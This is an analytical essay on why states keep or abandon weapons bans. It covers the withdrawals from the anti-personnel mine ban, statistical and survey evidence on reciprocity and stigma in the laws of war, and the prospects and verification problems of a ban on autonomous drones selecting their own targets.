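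Fewer states have recently joined the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention than have left it. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised it for joining "amid ongoing conflict on its own territory". The Marshall Islands and Tonga have also joined recently, and the convention now has 162 members.

### The case for leaving, and the replies

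The main reason the four defence ministers gave for leaving was that threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". They also said leaving would give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". When the five countries joined, between 2003 and 2012, a Russian invasion of a NATO or EU member seemed remote. Few opponents of the withdrawals dispute that the danger has grown. The campaign answers that the treaty was written for dangerous times, and that a ban on a weapon of war is of little use if it applies only while war is unlikely.

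The states that chose to leave the treaty also argue that mines would let a few soldiers hold a long line until reinforcements came. The three Baltic states have about six million people and little territory to fall back on, while Russia has more than 140 million people. Finland has a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia and could never man all of it. Liang points out that the United States had just suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend its NATO allies, so even the reinforcements were in some doubt. The argument is strongest for Estonia and Latvia, which are not among the states Abramson names as planning production. It is weakest for Poland, which has one of the largest armies in NATO and plans to make mines.

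Tamar Gabelnick, director of the ICBL, replied that Latvia could not reconcile its obligations under humanitarian law with a weapon "unable to distinguish between civilian and military targets". The ministers had promised to remain committed to that law, and they could argue that marked and recorded minefields on a border endanger few civilians. But fences fall down, armies lose maps, and front lines move. The defenders would also be putting their own land at risk. Croatia was declared free of mines in February 2026, 31 years after its war ended, according to a notice published with *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

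Abramson reports that some delegations at the Geneva meeting rejected the claim that mines have any military use worth weighing against the harm. That position is difficult to defend after Ukraine's experience in 2023. It is easier to argue that anti-tank mines, artillery and drones can provide most of the delay that anti-personnel mines do, though the American transfers of 2024 suggest that the United States, at least, did not think they could provide all of it.

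The argument about unequal obligations bears most directly on whether one side can keep to a ban when the other does not. The ban forbids Russia's neighbours to lay any mines but does not bind Russia. Ukraine's foreign ministry calls this "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". On this view, a ban that only one side observes helps the other, and may make an attack more likely by making it easier.

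The campaign and many of the states that stayed reply that members gave up mines to protect civilians, not in exchange for Russia doing the same. A mine does the same harm to a farmer whichever army laid it. Russia has also been outside the treaty from the start, and all five states that left knew this when they joined, so they cannot say that Russia broke a promise to them.

That answers the complaint of unfairness well, but it does not settle whether the ban makes people safer. A government that fears a Russian occupation, with the killings and deportations Ukraine has suffered, may decide that its own minefields would endanger its citizens less than a Russian advance. The campaign would have to show that the mines would do little to prevent the occupation, or that they would do more harm over the following decades than the occupation would. Neither side has published an estimate that another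 government could check. They disagree largely about the military value of a few weeks' delay and about how much weight to give to people the mines would injure thirty years later.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) called for "immediate and strong action" by the treaty's members against both the withdrawals and new use. The organization is partly concerned about the example the five countries set. If well-armed democracies say they need mines, armies and rebels elsewhere can say the same, and most mine victims live in places such as Myanmar and Syria.

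Norway makes a similar case from a similar geographic position. It belongs to NATO and shares a border of about 200 kilometres with Russia, but has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision to leave, because a weaker commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring groups around the world to use mines again. Norway has also committed 580 million kroner to protecting civilians from mines and other explosives and to strengthening the treaty, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Norway's decision shows that a neighbour of Russia can keep the ban. It is weaker evidence about Estonia or Finland, since Norway's frontier is short, remote and far from most of its population.

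In their final report in Geneva, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback, but did not condemn them. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Some of the governments that softened the language are allies of the withdrawing states and may one day have to help defend them. Stigma depends on what other states are willing to say and do, and in this case they were willing to do little.

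### What changed between 2014 and 2025

No country gave up its restraint because Russia refused to join the treaty. Finland and Poland joined thirteen years after it took effect, with Russia still outside. Russia's use of mines against a third party, Ukraine, did not quickly end that restraint either. All five countries stayed in the treaty for three years after the full-scale invasion and, if Ukraine's account is right, for about eleven years after Russia began using mines there. If they had acted on reciprocity alone, they would have left much earlier.

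A government at peace, unlike one at war, may never need a weapon, so it has to multiply the gain from having it by the chance of an invasion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that mines would be worth 40 to a country under attack, and that the country would lose 3 in reputation and money by leaving the treaty. If the chance of invasion is 2 per cent, the expected gain is 0.8 and the country stays. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, the expected gain is 6 and the country leaves, even though Russia's legal position and its conduct with mines have not changed.

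For these five countries, several factors changed within a short time. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made war seem more likely. Ukraine's failed offensive in 2023 made mines seem more valuable, at least to defence ministries. American doubts about NATO in early 2025 made it more likely that the five would have to fight for some weeks without much help. Leaving the treaty probably also became less damaging to a country's reputation, because the United States had supplied mines to Ukraine a few months earlier with little lasting damage to its standing, and because the five could leave almost together. The timing suggests that danger alone was not enough to make them leave, since the danger was plain in 2022 and none of them left that year.

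Retaliation played almost no part in these governments' decisions. Russia would mine the territory of a country it invaded whether or not that country used mines first, so *R* in the first section's inequality was close to zero throughout. The governments held back for as long as they did because the gain seemed small, their stocks were gone and mines were shameful. Once the gain no longer seemed small, they left the treaty, though shame made them slower to leave and more careful about their wording.

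## What comparisons across many wars and opinion surveys show

The five governments that left the mine ban had several reasons, and they left too close together in time to show which mattered most. The reasons are also hard to separate for the other weapons. Four weapons are too few to distinguish between six possible explanations: fear, stigma, habit, low military value, permitted substitutes and unconditional law. Even Legro's comparison of submarines, bombing and gas had only eight cases.

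The choice of cases causes a further problem, because historians tend to study restraint that surprised people. Suppose ten governments feel the same revulsion at a weapon, and only two of them refrain from using it after an enemy does. A researcher who studies only those two will find revulsion in both and may conclude that it prevents retaliation in kind, although the other eight felt it too and used the weapon. Data on many wars can show how often restraint fails. Survey experiments can vary one feature of an attack while holding the others constant, which researchers cannot do with real wars.

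### How often enemies copy each other's violations

The political scientist James Morrow has done the most thorough statistical work on whether states obey the laws of war. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) argues that states enforce these laws on each other through reciprocity, and that reciprocity is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. The draft of his later book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), gives fuller evidence, covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side's compliance on subjects such as prisoners, bombing and gas. The scores have four levels, from full compliance to none, based on how serious and how frequent the violations were.

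Enemies usually behaved alike, with scores no more than one level apart in more than 90 per cent of cases. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, but it may also arise because both armies are fighting the same brutal war. Morrow finds that compliance was worse in more intense wars.

Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days, and a 95 per cent chance within a month. These estimates suggest that restraint is unlikely to survive a breach, but they average over very different subjects and count minor violations as well as major ones. Morrow also warns that they do not prove the second violation was a response to the first.

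His counts for each subject show that weapons differ from the treatment of people:

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides did | Both, as a share of pairs with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 | 70% |
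| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 | 78% |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 | 90% |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 | 91% |

In 14 of the 23 pairs (61 per cent) where one side used chemical or biological weapons, the other side never did. This is a much higher rate of restraint than the estimates of timing would suggest. But with only 23 pairs, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about 41 to 78 per cent even if the pairs were independent. They are not independent, because one large war can supply several pairs.

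Morrow's scoring also exaggerates the contrast. Where he had evidence about only one side, he assumed that the other had killed some prisoners, civilians and wounded soldiers, as even disciplined armies do, but had not used gas. He also counted states without gas as complying, reasoning that they could have made some. Many of the 14 may therefore fail the first question in the test for surviving restraint, which is whether the state could have used the weapon.

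Most of the 14 also had very little to respond to. Morrow lists 16 cases in which one side complied fully while the other frequently committed serious violations. The only one involving gas is Belgium, which did not use it against Germany in the First World War. Ethiopia, China and Iran were attacked with gas but are not on the list, so the scoring must either rate those attacks as infrequent or count the three countries as having used gas themselves. Historians could challenge both judgements. In about half of the 16 cases, the side that complied had little means of retaliating. Morrow finds at most seven in which it consciously decided to hold back, and most of those concern the care of enemy wounded. He concludes that one-sided restraint is rare when the other side's violations are frequent and serious.

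The data capture American restraint towards Japan poorly because they record only what each pair of enemies did to each other. Japan's gas attacks on China count against Japan in its war with China but not in its war with the United States. The data therefore don't distinguish a government that holds back after an attack on a third party from one whose enemy has kept the rules.

### Whether it helps that both sides have ratified

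Morrow thinks states signal their intentions by ratifying a treaty, so when both enemies have ratified, each expects the other to comply and to retaliate against violations. He estimates that responses to violations are 28 to 162 per cent stronger when both sides have ratified than when one or neither has. If he is right, ratification by both enemies makes a first violation less likely, but if one does occur, the other side is less likely to show restraint.

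The evidence that such treaties prevent first breaches of weapons rules is weaker than it looks. Morrow groups together gas, bombing, conduct at sea and ceasefires as subjects on which ordinary soldiers have few chances to break the rules by themselves. Both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of the pairs where both had ratified the relevant treaty (59 of 104), and in 37 per cent of those where neither had (44 of 119). But no treaty on bombing ever took effect, so all 80 bombing pairs fall into the second group. Without them, that group's rate of full compliance is 62 per cent (24 of 39), and the advantage of ratification disappears. Morrow's full statistical model allows for differences between subjects, so the raw counts do not refute him, but they show how much depends on the model. He also finds that once somebody had broken the rules on these four subjects, joint ratification neither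 strengthened reciprocity nor improved compliance.

Compliance was worst in the 106 pairs of opponents in which only one side had ratified. Morrow infers that unilateral restraint "is not a good thing", and the result seems to support Ukraine's complaint that a one-sided ban favours the aggressor. But a state may refuse to join a treaty because it already plans to do what the treaty forbids. Its violations would then explain the poor record, regardless of whether its enemy had ratified.

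Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ratification from other causes. About 4 per cent of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet ones. The Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's argument. But the Nazis also regarded Slavs as inferior, which explains the difference at least as well.

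The legal scholar Adam Chilton uses this example in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the published book. He admires the book's method but doubts how well the results will apply to future wars. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification is little evidence of which states mean to keep them. Most recent wars have also been civil wars, which Morrow leaves out. The first objection applies to the Chemical Weapons Convention too, but much less to the mine ban, which still divides states into members and non-members.

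### Treaties and the killing of civilians

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, found that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer enemy civilians on purpose than states that had not. They estimated these deaths for each side in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. The result was the same for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when the two world wars were left out.

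A state's strategy and aims did predict how many civilians it killed. States killed significantly more in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and in wars for expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that armies kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morrow graded behaviour on many subjects, including the treatment of civilians, while Valentino and colleagues looked only at civilian deaths. Morrow's data also show the worst compliance in the treatment of civilians. Death counts can also miss a real effect, because many wars lack reliable figures and researchers have to judge which deaths were intentional.

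These findings suggest that restraint after a defection depends on *G*, the gain from use in the first section's inequality. If an army attacks civilians because it expects to gain from it, an enemy's breach matters mainly by changing what the army hopes to achieve. But any army can kill civilians with the weapons it already has. A ban on a particular weapon may be easier to keep, because a government first has to build the weapon and issue it to its troops.

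### Norms and deterrence compared

Political scientists have also used Morrow's data to test whether norms or deterrence better explains why states did not use chemical weapons. For every year of each twentieth-century war between states, they recorded whether each side used chemical weapons on the other. Among states that had these weapons, norms explained non-use better than deterrence did.

Limiting the comparison to states with chemical weapons avoids counting Ethiopia, which had none, as restrained. Measuring a norm is harder, and the researchers call their measures experimental. A count of treaty members, for example, would rise over the century as gas masks improved, so researchers could credit the norm for restraint that came from better protection. The analysis also excludes civil wars, so it omits Syria, the best-known recent user of gas.

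The result mostly concerns whether states use chemical weapons first. Chemical attacks were rare, so in most of the years studied neither side had a violation to respond to. A norm that keeps states from using gas first could still collapse once an enemy has used it, and the reservations to the Geneva Protocol openly allowed retaliation.

### Would the public approve?

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about imaginary strikes on a munitions factory in China or Russia, in a scenario where both countries were fighting Japan. Each person read about ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly and independently varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and whether the strike would kill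 "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. This lets them separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of the deaths it causes.

| Change in the imaginary strike | Change in approval on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological weapons | −0.76 |
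| Nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Allison and colleagues describe the number of deaths as the strongest influence, and 71 per cent of respondents said it was very important. But on the approval scale, replacing conventional weapons with chemical ones reduced support for a strike more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. This is good evidence of stigma, because people who cared only about consequences would not rate a chemical strike lower than a conventional one that killed as many people and was as likely to succeed.

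Stigma also reduced the value people put on success. Better odds of success raised approval of a conventional strike by 0.27 points but of a biological one by only about 0.09. When people chose between a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 per cent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* notes that the non-nuclear strike was seven times as likely to fail.

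Respondents did not seem to be thinking mainly of retaliation. About 87 per cent expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost the same share expected one after a chemical strike. But the survey did not measure how severe they expected the counterattack to be. Someone who expected missiles in one case and nerve gas in the other would have given the same answer to both questions.

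Earlier experiments found a much weaker aversion to nuclear weapons. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), as described by Allison and colleagues, gave Americans a choice between nuclear and conventional strikes on an al-Qaeda affiliate, and respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it was more effective. People who opposed nuclear use mainly said it might set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States, which is closer to fear than to revulsion. In a 2017 experiment by Sagan and Valentino, a majority would have backed nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Dolan's account of 1945 predicts this result, since respondents had to weigh soldiers' lives against the use of nuclear weapons.

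Differences in survey design probably explain much of the disagreement. Al-Qaeda and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while China and Russia can. The earlier surveys also offered at most one alternative, usually conventional, but the 2023 survey offered five. People may accept a weapon that seems to be the only way to save an army, even if they would rule out using it on a factory that their government could destroy by other means.

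Researchers also disagree about which weapon people dislike most. Smetana and colleagues (2023) found that Americans objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) found that many people who say they hold the norm against chemical weapons are "insincere". Their stated opposition may still discourage leaders from using gas, because a leader who hears only condemnation will expect a public backlash for ordering an attack. But an enemy's gas attack would give these people an excuse to say what they really think, and public opposition could then shrink very quickly.

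### Why surveys and war records disagree

Surveys find strong aversions to particular weapons, but in the war records, treaties did little to protect civilians and enemies often copied each other's violations. These findings differ partly because the public does not decide which weapons to use. It can influence the people who do. Other experiments have found that British members of parliament change their views on foreign policy when they see polling, and that public opposition makes military officers more cautious about recommending force. But a survey respondent loses nothing if an imaginary strike on a factory fails. General Marshall had real casualties to consider in 1945, and he thought the government could manage public opinion about gas.

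Unlike surveys, war records contain real decisions, but they seldom show the reasons for them. In 79 of Morrow's 102 pairs, neither side used chemical or biological weapons, which may be because of stigma, fear, a lack of weapons or a war that ended too soon. Statistical controls cannot fully separate these causes because so few pairs contain a breach and the breaches differ so much in scale.

Surveys could fill this gap by telling people that the enemy has already used the weapon. The 2023 experiment instead described an imaginary war in which no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had yet been used, so every such strike would have been a first use. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, which comes closer to the question, found qualified support for the idea that public opinion in democracies puts pressure on governments to obey the laws of war when people expect the enemy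 to obey them too. If so, some of that pressure would disappear when the enemy stopped obeying them. Most of the American soldiers surveyed in 1944 also distinguished first use from retaliation.

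## Reciprocity and military value applied to autonomous weapons

People are less willing to keep a ban once they learn that the enemy has broken it, but violations of a ban on autonomous weapons may never be detected. According to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), a drone with no connection to its operator picked its own targets and killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A witness in the street would have seen much the same thing if a pilot had been steering the drone through its camera.

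### What armies use at the end of 2026

Drones vary in how autonomous they are. Software may keep a drone on course without satellite navigation, or steer it through the last seconds of an attack on a target that an operator has picked. A drone counts as an autonomous weapon here only if its software also picks the target.

News reports often use "AI drones" as a catch-all term, so it is hard to tell how common autonomous weapons are. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine use drones with AI. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (Blanchard) states that autonomous weapons cause casualties in that war every day. But activists cited in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) say that armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few cases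 and have not adopted them widely.

Russia seems to be ahead of Ukraine in autonomous weapons. It began work on autonomous guidance in 2023, and some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The software runs on small computer boards that anyone can buy for about $100. In September 2026 the Russian state broadcaster RT reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, had conceded Russia's lead. He said that Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine did not yet use such software on a large scale. RT had an obvious reason to publicise the remark, but it fits what Ukrainian analysts report.

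Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight on 2 December 2026, killing 10 people and injuring 59, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026). Kryzhanivska reports that the attack included drones with autonomous guidance, and cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against the city in 48 hours. Luzghin believes Russia is using Kyiv as a test range, adjusting its guidance software and checking the results in videos that civilians publish.

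### National policies and the Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not ban any type of weapon. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the United States would largely let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. Russia and Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, and Britain did not support the call for negotiations by 50 states, including France and Germany.

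Support for some kind of rule is nevertheless broad. The UN General Assembly had already asked the members of the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a further resolution on 29 October 2026. Such a vote commits a government to little. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count of states in favour of a binding agreement was lower, at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

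The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News reports the same outcome.

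Governments have until 2028 to work out an agreement, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, any member can block an agreement. Russia's attacks on Kyiv may violate the law that protects civilians from every kind of weapon, but Russia has not broken a ban on autonomous weapons, because none exists. The historical cases can only help predict what would happen if governments agreed on a ban and someone broke it.

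Reciprocity could protect a ban on autonomous weapons under four conditions. Both sides have to agree on what the ban prohibits. The victim of a breach has to be able to detect it and identify who was responsible. The victim's response has to hurt the violator, and the two sides have to expect further dealings with each other.

### A line both sides recognise

Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas". AI is a general-purpose technology, and armies use it to schedule repairs and sort photographs as well as to guide weapons. They say giving up AI would be like nineteenth-century states promising to fight without any industrial products. Those states did restrict particular products, such as exploding bullets, so a rule about one military use of AI may still be possible.

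Target selection is the most likely candidate for restriction. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS), which prepared the Geneva meeting, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group's earlier working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes the weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Agreement on this description was provisional because the experts treated no part of the text as settled until all of it was.

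It is hard to say when selection takes place. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack any tank in a square ten kilometres wide. The officer has chosen a kind of target and an area, and the software has chosen the tank. Russia could say that a human made the decision, and Ukraine could dispute that. Or suppose an operator approves each target on a screen but has two seconds to do it. Both armies could claim to be keeping the rule while using their weapons almost as an army that ignored it would.

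A narrower rule would ban systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control. The lawyer Natalie Nunn proposes this, along with strict regulation of other autonomous functions, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). Navies could still use guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which they have had for decades because sailors cannot react fast enough. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly distinguishes mines for people from mines for tanks. Both rules have a similar weakness, since attacking a tank usually means attacking the people inside.

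Nunn disagrees with Scharre and Lamberth about how to write such a rule. Scharre and Lamberth favour rules about what a weapon is for, as in the ban on blinding lasers, because nobody can predict the technical details of a new weapon. Nunn would regulate what a system may do, whatever its makers call it. She points to the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons, which cover only munitions "primarily designed" to burn and left states arguing for years about weapons that burn people as a side effect.

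Nunn's approach is safer for drones. Software that recognises men carrying rifles has a fairly obvious purpose. But a drone could carry a general image-recognition program that identifies people, cars and doorways equally well, and its maker could say the program was for navigation.

### Seeing a breach and knowing who did it

In Ukraine, the victims of a drone attack usually know which country sent the drone. It is much harder to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, because the difference may be a single software setting. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one.

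If a drone turns towards a target while receiving no radio signal, software is probably steering it. But the operator may have picked the target before the signal was lost, or the drone may have been flying to coordinates entered before launch. A signal does not prove that a pilot chose the target, either. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian long-range attack drones that carry cameras and relay radio signals to one another in a network. Over Kyiv, it may be hard to tell a drone steered through such a network from one that steers itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a computer able to recognise targets, but not necessarily that anyone had switched that function on.

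Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways to check compliance, and cheap drones are a hard case for all of them. Inspectors could examine the software, but an army could load a different version after they left, far faster than it could build a missile. States could ban something visible, such as every small armed drone, whatever its software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 14 November 2026 reports that Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros that year to buy 9 million drones. Neither side in that war is going to give up its drones to make a rule about software easier to verify.

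States could also regulate how a machine behaves, for example how close an unmanned warship may come to another ship. Such rules suit peacetime, when crews can watch and complain. The remaining option is to control computer chips, as the United States did in 2020 when it cut off the Chinese company Huawei's access to advanced chips. Chip controls might work for AI systems that need a data centre, but they would not stop an army from buying $100 computer boards.

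Nunn adds that treaties could require weapons to keep logs, so that investigators can later establish what a system did and under which settings. Logs would help a government that wanted to prove its innocence and might help a court after the war. They would help much less during the war, because the army that launched the drone would hold the logs and could withhold or alter them.

A government may miss a breach of the ban or wrongly conclude that one has happened. The second error may be more dangerous. If soldiers believe that every drone flying without a radio signal is autonomous, their government may abandon a ban that its enemy is still keeping.

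### An answer that hurts

Fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks in Europe partly because retaliation would have brought a new kind of harm, as nobody had yet gassed London or Berlin. Autonomy adds less to the harm an enemy already suffers. Both armies in Ukraine use piloted drones in enormous numbers, and a strike is no less deadly to a soldier when a pilot chooses the target. If Ukraine threatened to let its drones select targets themselves, Russia would have only the additional hits to fear.

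Those extra hits might still matter, and Ukraine can make them far from the front. Its long-range drones reached a target almost 3,000 kilometres away in November 2026, according to Kryzhanivska. But once Russia is using autonomous drones as freely as it can, the harm from further retaliation (*R* in the first section's inequality) is close to zero, so fear of it gives Ukraine little reason to hold back.

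Beskrestnov presented Ukraine's limited use of such drones as the result of a technical lag, so calling it restraint would be a mistake. Ukraine may soon catch up, as Britain did with gas in 1915.

States can retaliate without using the banned weapon themselves. Scharre and Lamberth recount that in the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found with one. That threat was criminal, and it could work only because the bayonet was easy to see and its owner was within reach. The person who launches an autonomous drone may be hundreds of kilometres away. Other governments could impose sanctions, but they would first have to agree that a breach had occurred.

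### A relationship that continues

Reciprocity also works only if a state that gains by breaking a rule today expects its victim to be able to retaliate later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why a large expected lead in AI weakens this expectation. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their "power-shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may seem trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. States usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, but a country that expects to dominate its rivals may not expect them to have another chance to retaliate.

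A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a state breaks an agreement and its victim retaliates every month for as long as it can. If each month of retaliation costs the violator *L*, and *w* is the chance that a victim able to retaliate in one month can still do so in the next, the expected cost of retaliation is

*R = L × (w + w² + w³ + …) = L × w / (1 − w)*

Suppose *L* is 4 and the other invented figures are the same as in the first section: a gain of 30 from using the weapon, 10 for stigma and 8 for changing equipment and doctrine. If *w* is 0.9, *R* is 36. Adding stigma and the changes gives 54, well above the gain, so the state keeps the agreement. If the state expects a new AI system to cripple its victim, *w* might fall to 0.5. *R* is then only 4, the total is 22, and the state breaks the agreement. Its enemy can make the same calculation and may act first.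 Patell and Guest worry that a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind could start a war to prevent it.

They also describe a "type-shift problem", which is that a government's intentions may change. A promise from today's leaders is weak evidence of what their successors will want, or of what the same leaders will want once they have overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest do not think these problems make restraint hopeless. It is far from certain that AI can give any country such dominance. A rival that doubts it, or that expects to catch up within a few years, needs much less reassurance than one sure of permanent defeat. Some reassurance may be enough to make preventive war look like a bad risk.

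The power-shift problem also applies much less to drones than to the most advanced AI. When the computer costs $100, a lead may last only months, and each side can expect to face the other's version soon. An AI system that planned whole campaigns better than any general staff might give its owner a longer lead, but it might also need large data centres, which are easier for outsiders to find than a setting on a drone. Reciprocity is therefore hard to rely on for drones because neither side can easily see a breach, even though both can keep retaliating. For the most powerful systems, the two sides might be able to monitor the hardware, but the one that is ahead may stop caring how the other responds.

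A false belief that AI will bring an advantage could do similar damage. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armies that regard AI as "game-changing" may refuse limits on it before anyone knows its military value.

### When a drone loses its radio link

Expanding bullets were easy for most armies to give up because they added little to ordinary ones, but autonomy can add a great deal to a drone. The operator of an ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to see through its camera and steer, and if the enemy jams the link, the drone usually misses. Blanchard lists the ability to work without a constant link among the main military attractions of autonomy.

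Suppose that an army launches 100 drones at an enemy position. Of the drones that keep their link to the operator, 60 per cent hit. Half of those that lose the link do so after the operator has picked a target, and 50 per cent of these hit if their software can finish the attack. The other half lose the link earlier and can hit only if their software can find a target by itself, in which case 40 per cent do. The table gives the number of hits based on these invented figures.

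| What the software can do | Light jamming: 20 drones lose the link | Heavy jamming: 80 drones lose the link |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the operator steers throughout | 48 | 12 |
| Finish an attack on a target the operator picked | 53 | 32 |
| Also find and pick a target | 57 | 48 |

Compared with operators steering all the way, full autonomy raises the number of hits from 48 to 57 under light jamming and from 12 to 48 under heavy jamming. An army that gave it up under heavy jamming would lose most of its drones' hits. Giving up expanding bullets in a European war meant no comparable loss. The gain from autonomy also depends largely on how much the enemy jams, so each new jammer that Ukraine installs gives Russia another reason to make its drones autonomous, and vice versa.

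The middle row of the table offers some hope for a ban. If a rule allows software to finish an attack on a target that a person has picked, the gain from letting it pick the target too falls to 4 hits under light jamming and 16 under heavy jamming. The permitted software would serve as a substitute for the banned kind, as dazzlers do for blinding lasers. Armies can also keep a human in control by steering some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits the range, or by using the relay networks that Moroziuk describes.

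Links can also fail without jamming. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, disrupted Ukrainian crews that hunt Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had failed, according to Kryzhanivska. A commander who has been through this will want weapons that need no link, even if the enemy has no jammers.

The table counts every hit as equal, which suits an isolated trench but not a city. Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that a Russian drone jammed over Kyiv normally keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, but under another program it strikes anywhere (a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report appeared in early December). *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that jamming cannot bring such drones down or redirect them, and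 that Ukraine imports all the missiles that work well against them. On 2 and 3 December the drones hit a car park beside the opera house, damaged the German embassy and killed at least four people at a shopping centre.

It is not known which of these hits followed jamming. But a drone that strikes whatever is below it adds almost nothing to an attack on a power station or a barracks, unless the attacker also wants to frighten people or does not care whom the drone kills.

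### Launching nuclear weapons

Under heavy jamming, removing the human operator can determine whether a weapon hits its target. Removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons would usually save only a few minutes. Those minutes are worth little to a country with missile submarines at sea, because it can retaliate after a surprise attack even if its leaders take hours to decide. An error could destroy the country that made it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which required neither country to give up much.

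Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. That lack of verification would ruin an agreement that depended on reciprocity. It does much less damage to restraint based on low marginal utility, because a state that gains nothing from automatic launch has no reason to adopt it, whatever its rival does. If the United States learned that Russia had let a computer decide whether to launch, it would have good reasons to protect its own submarines and warn Moscow of the danger, but almost no reason to copy the system.

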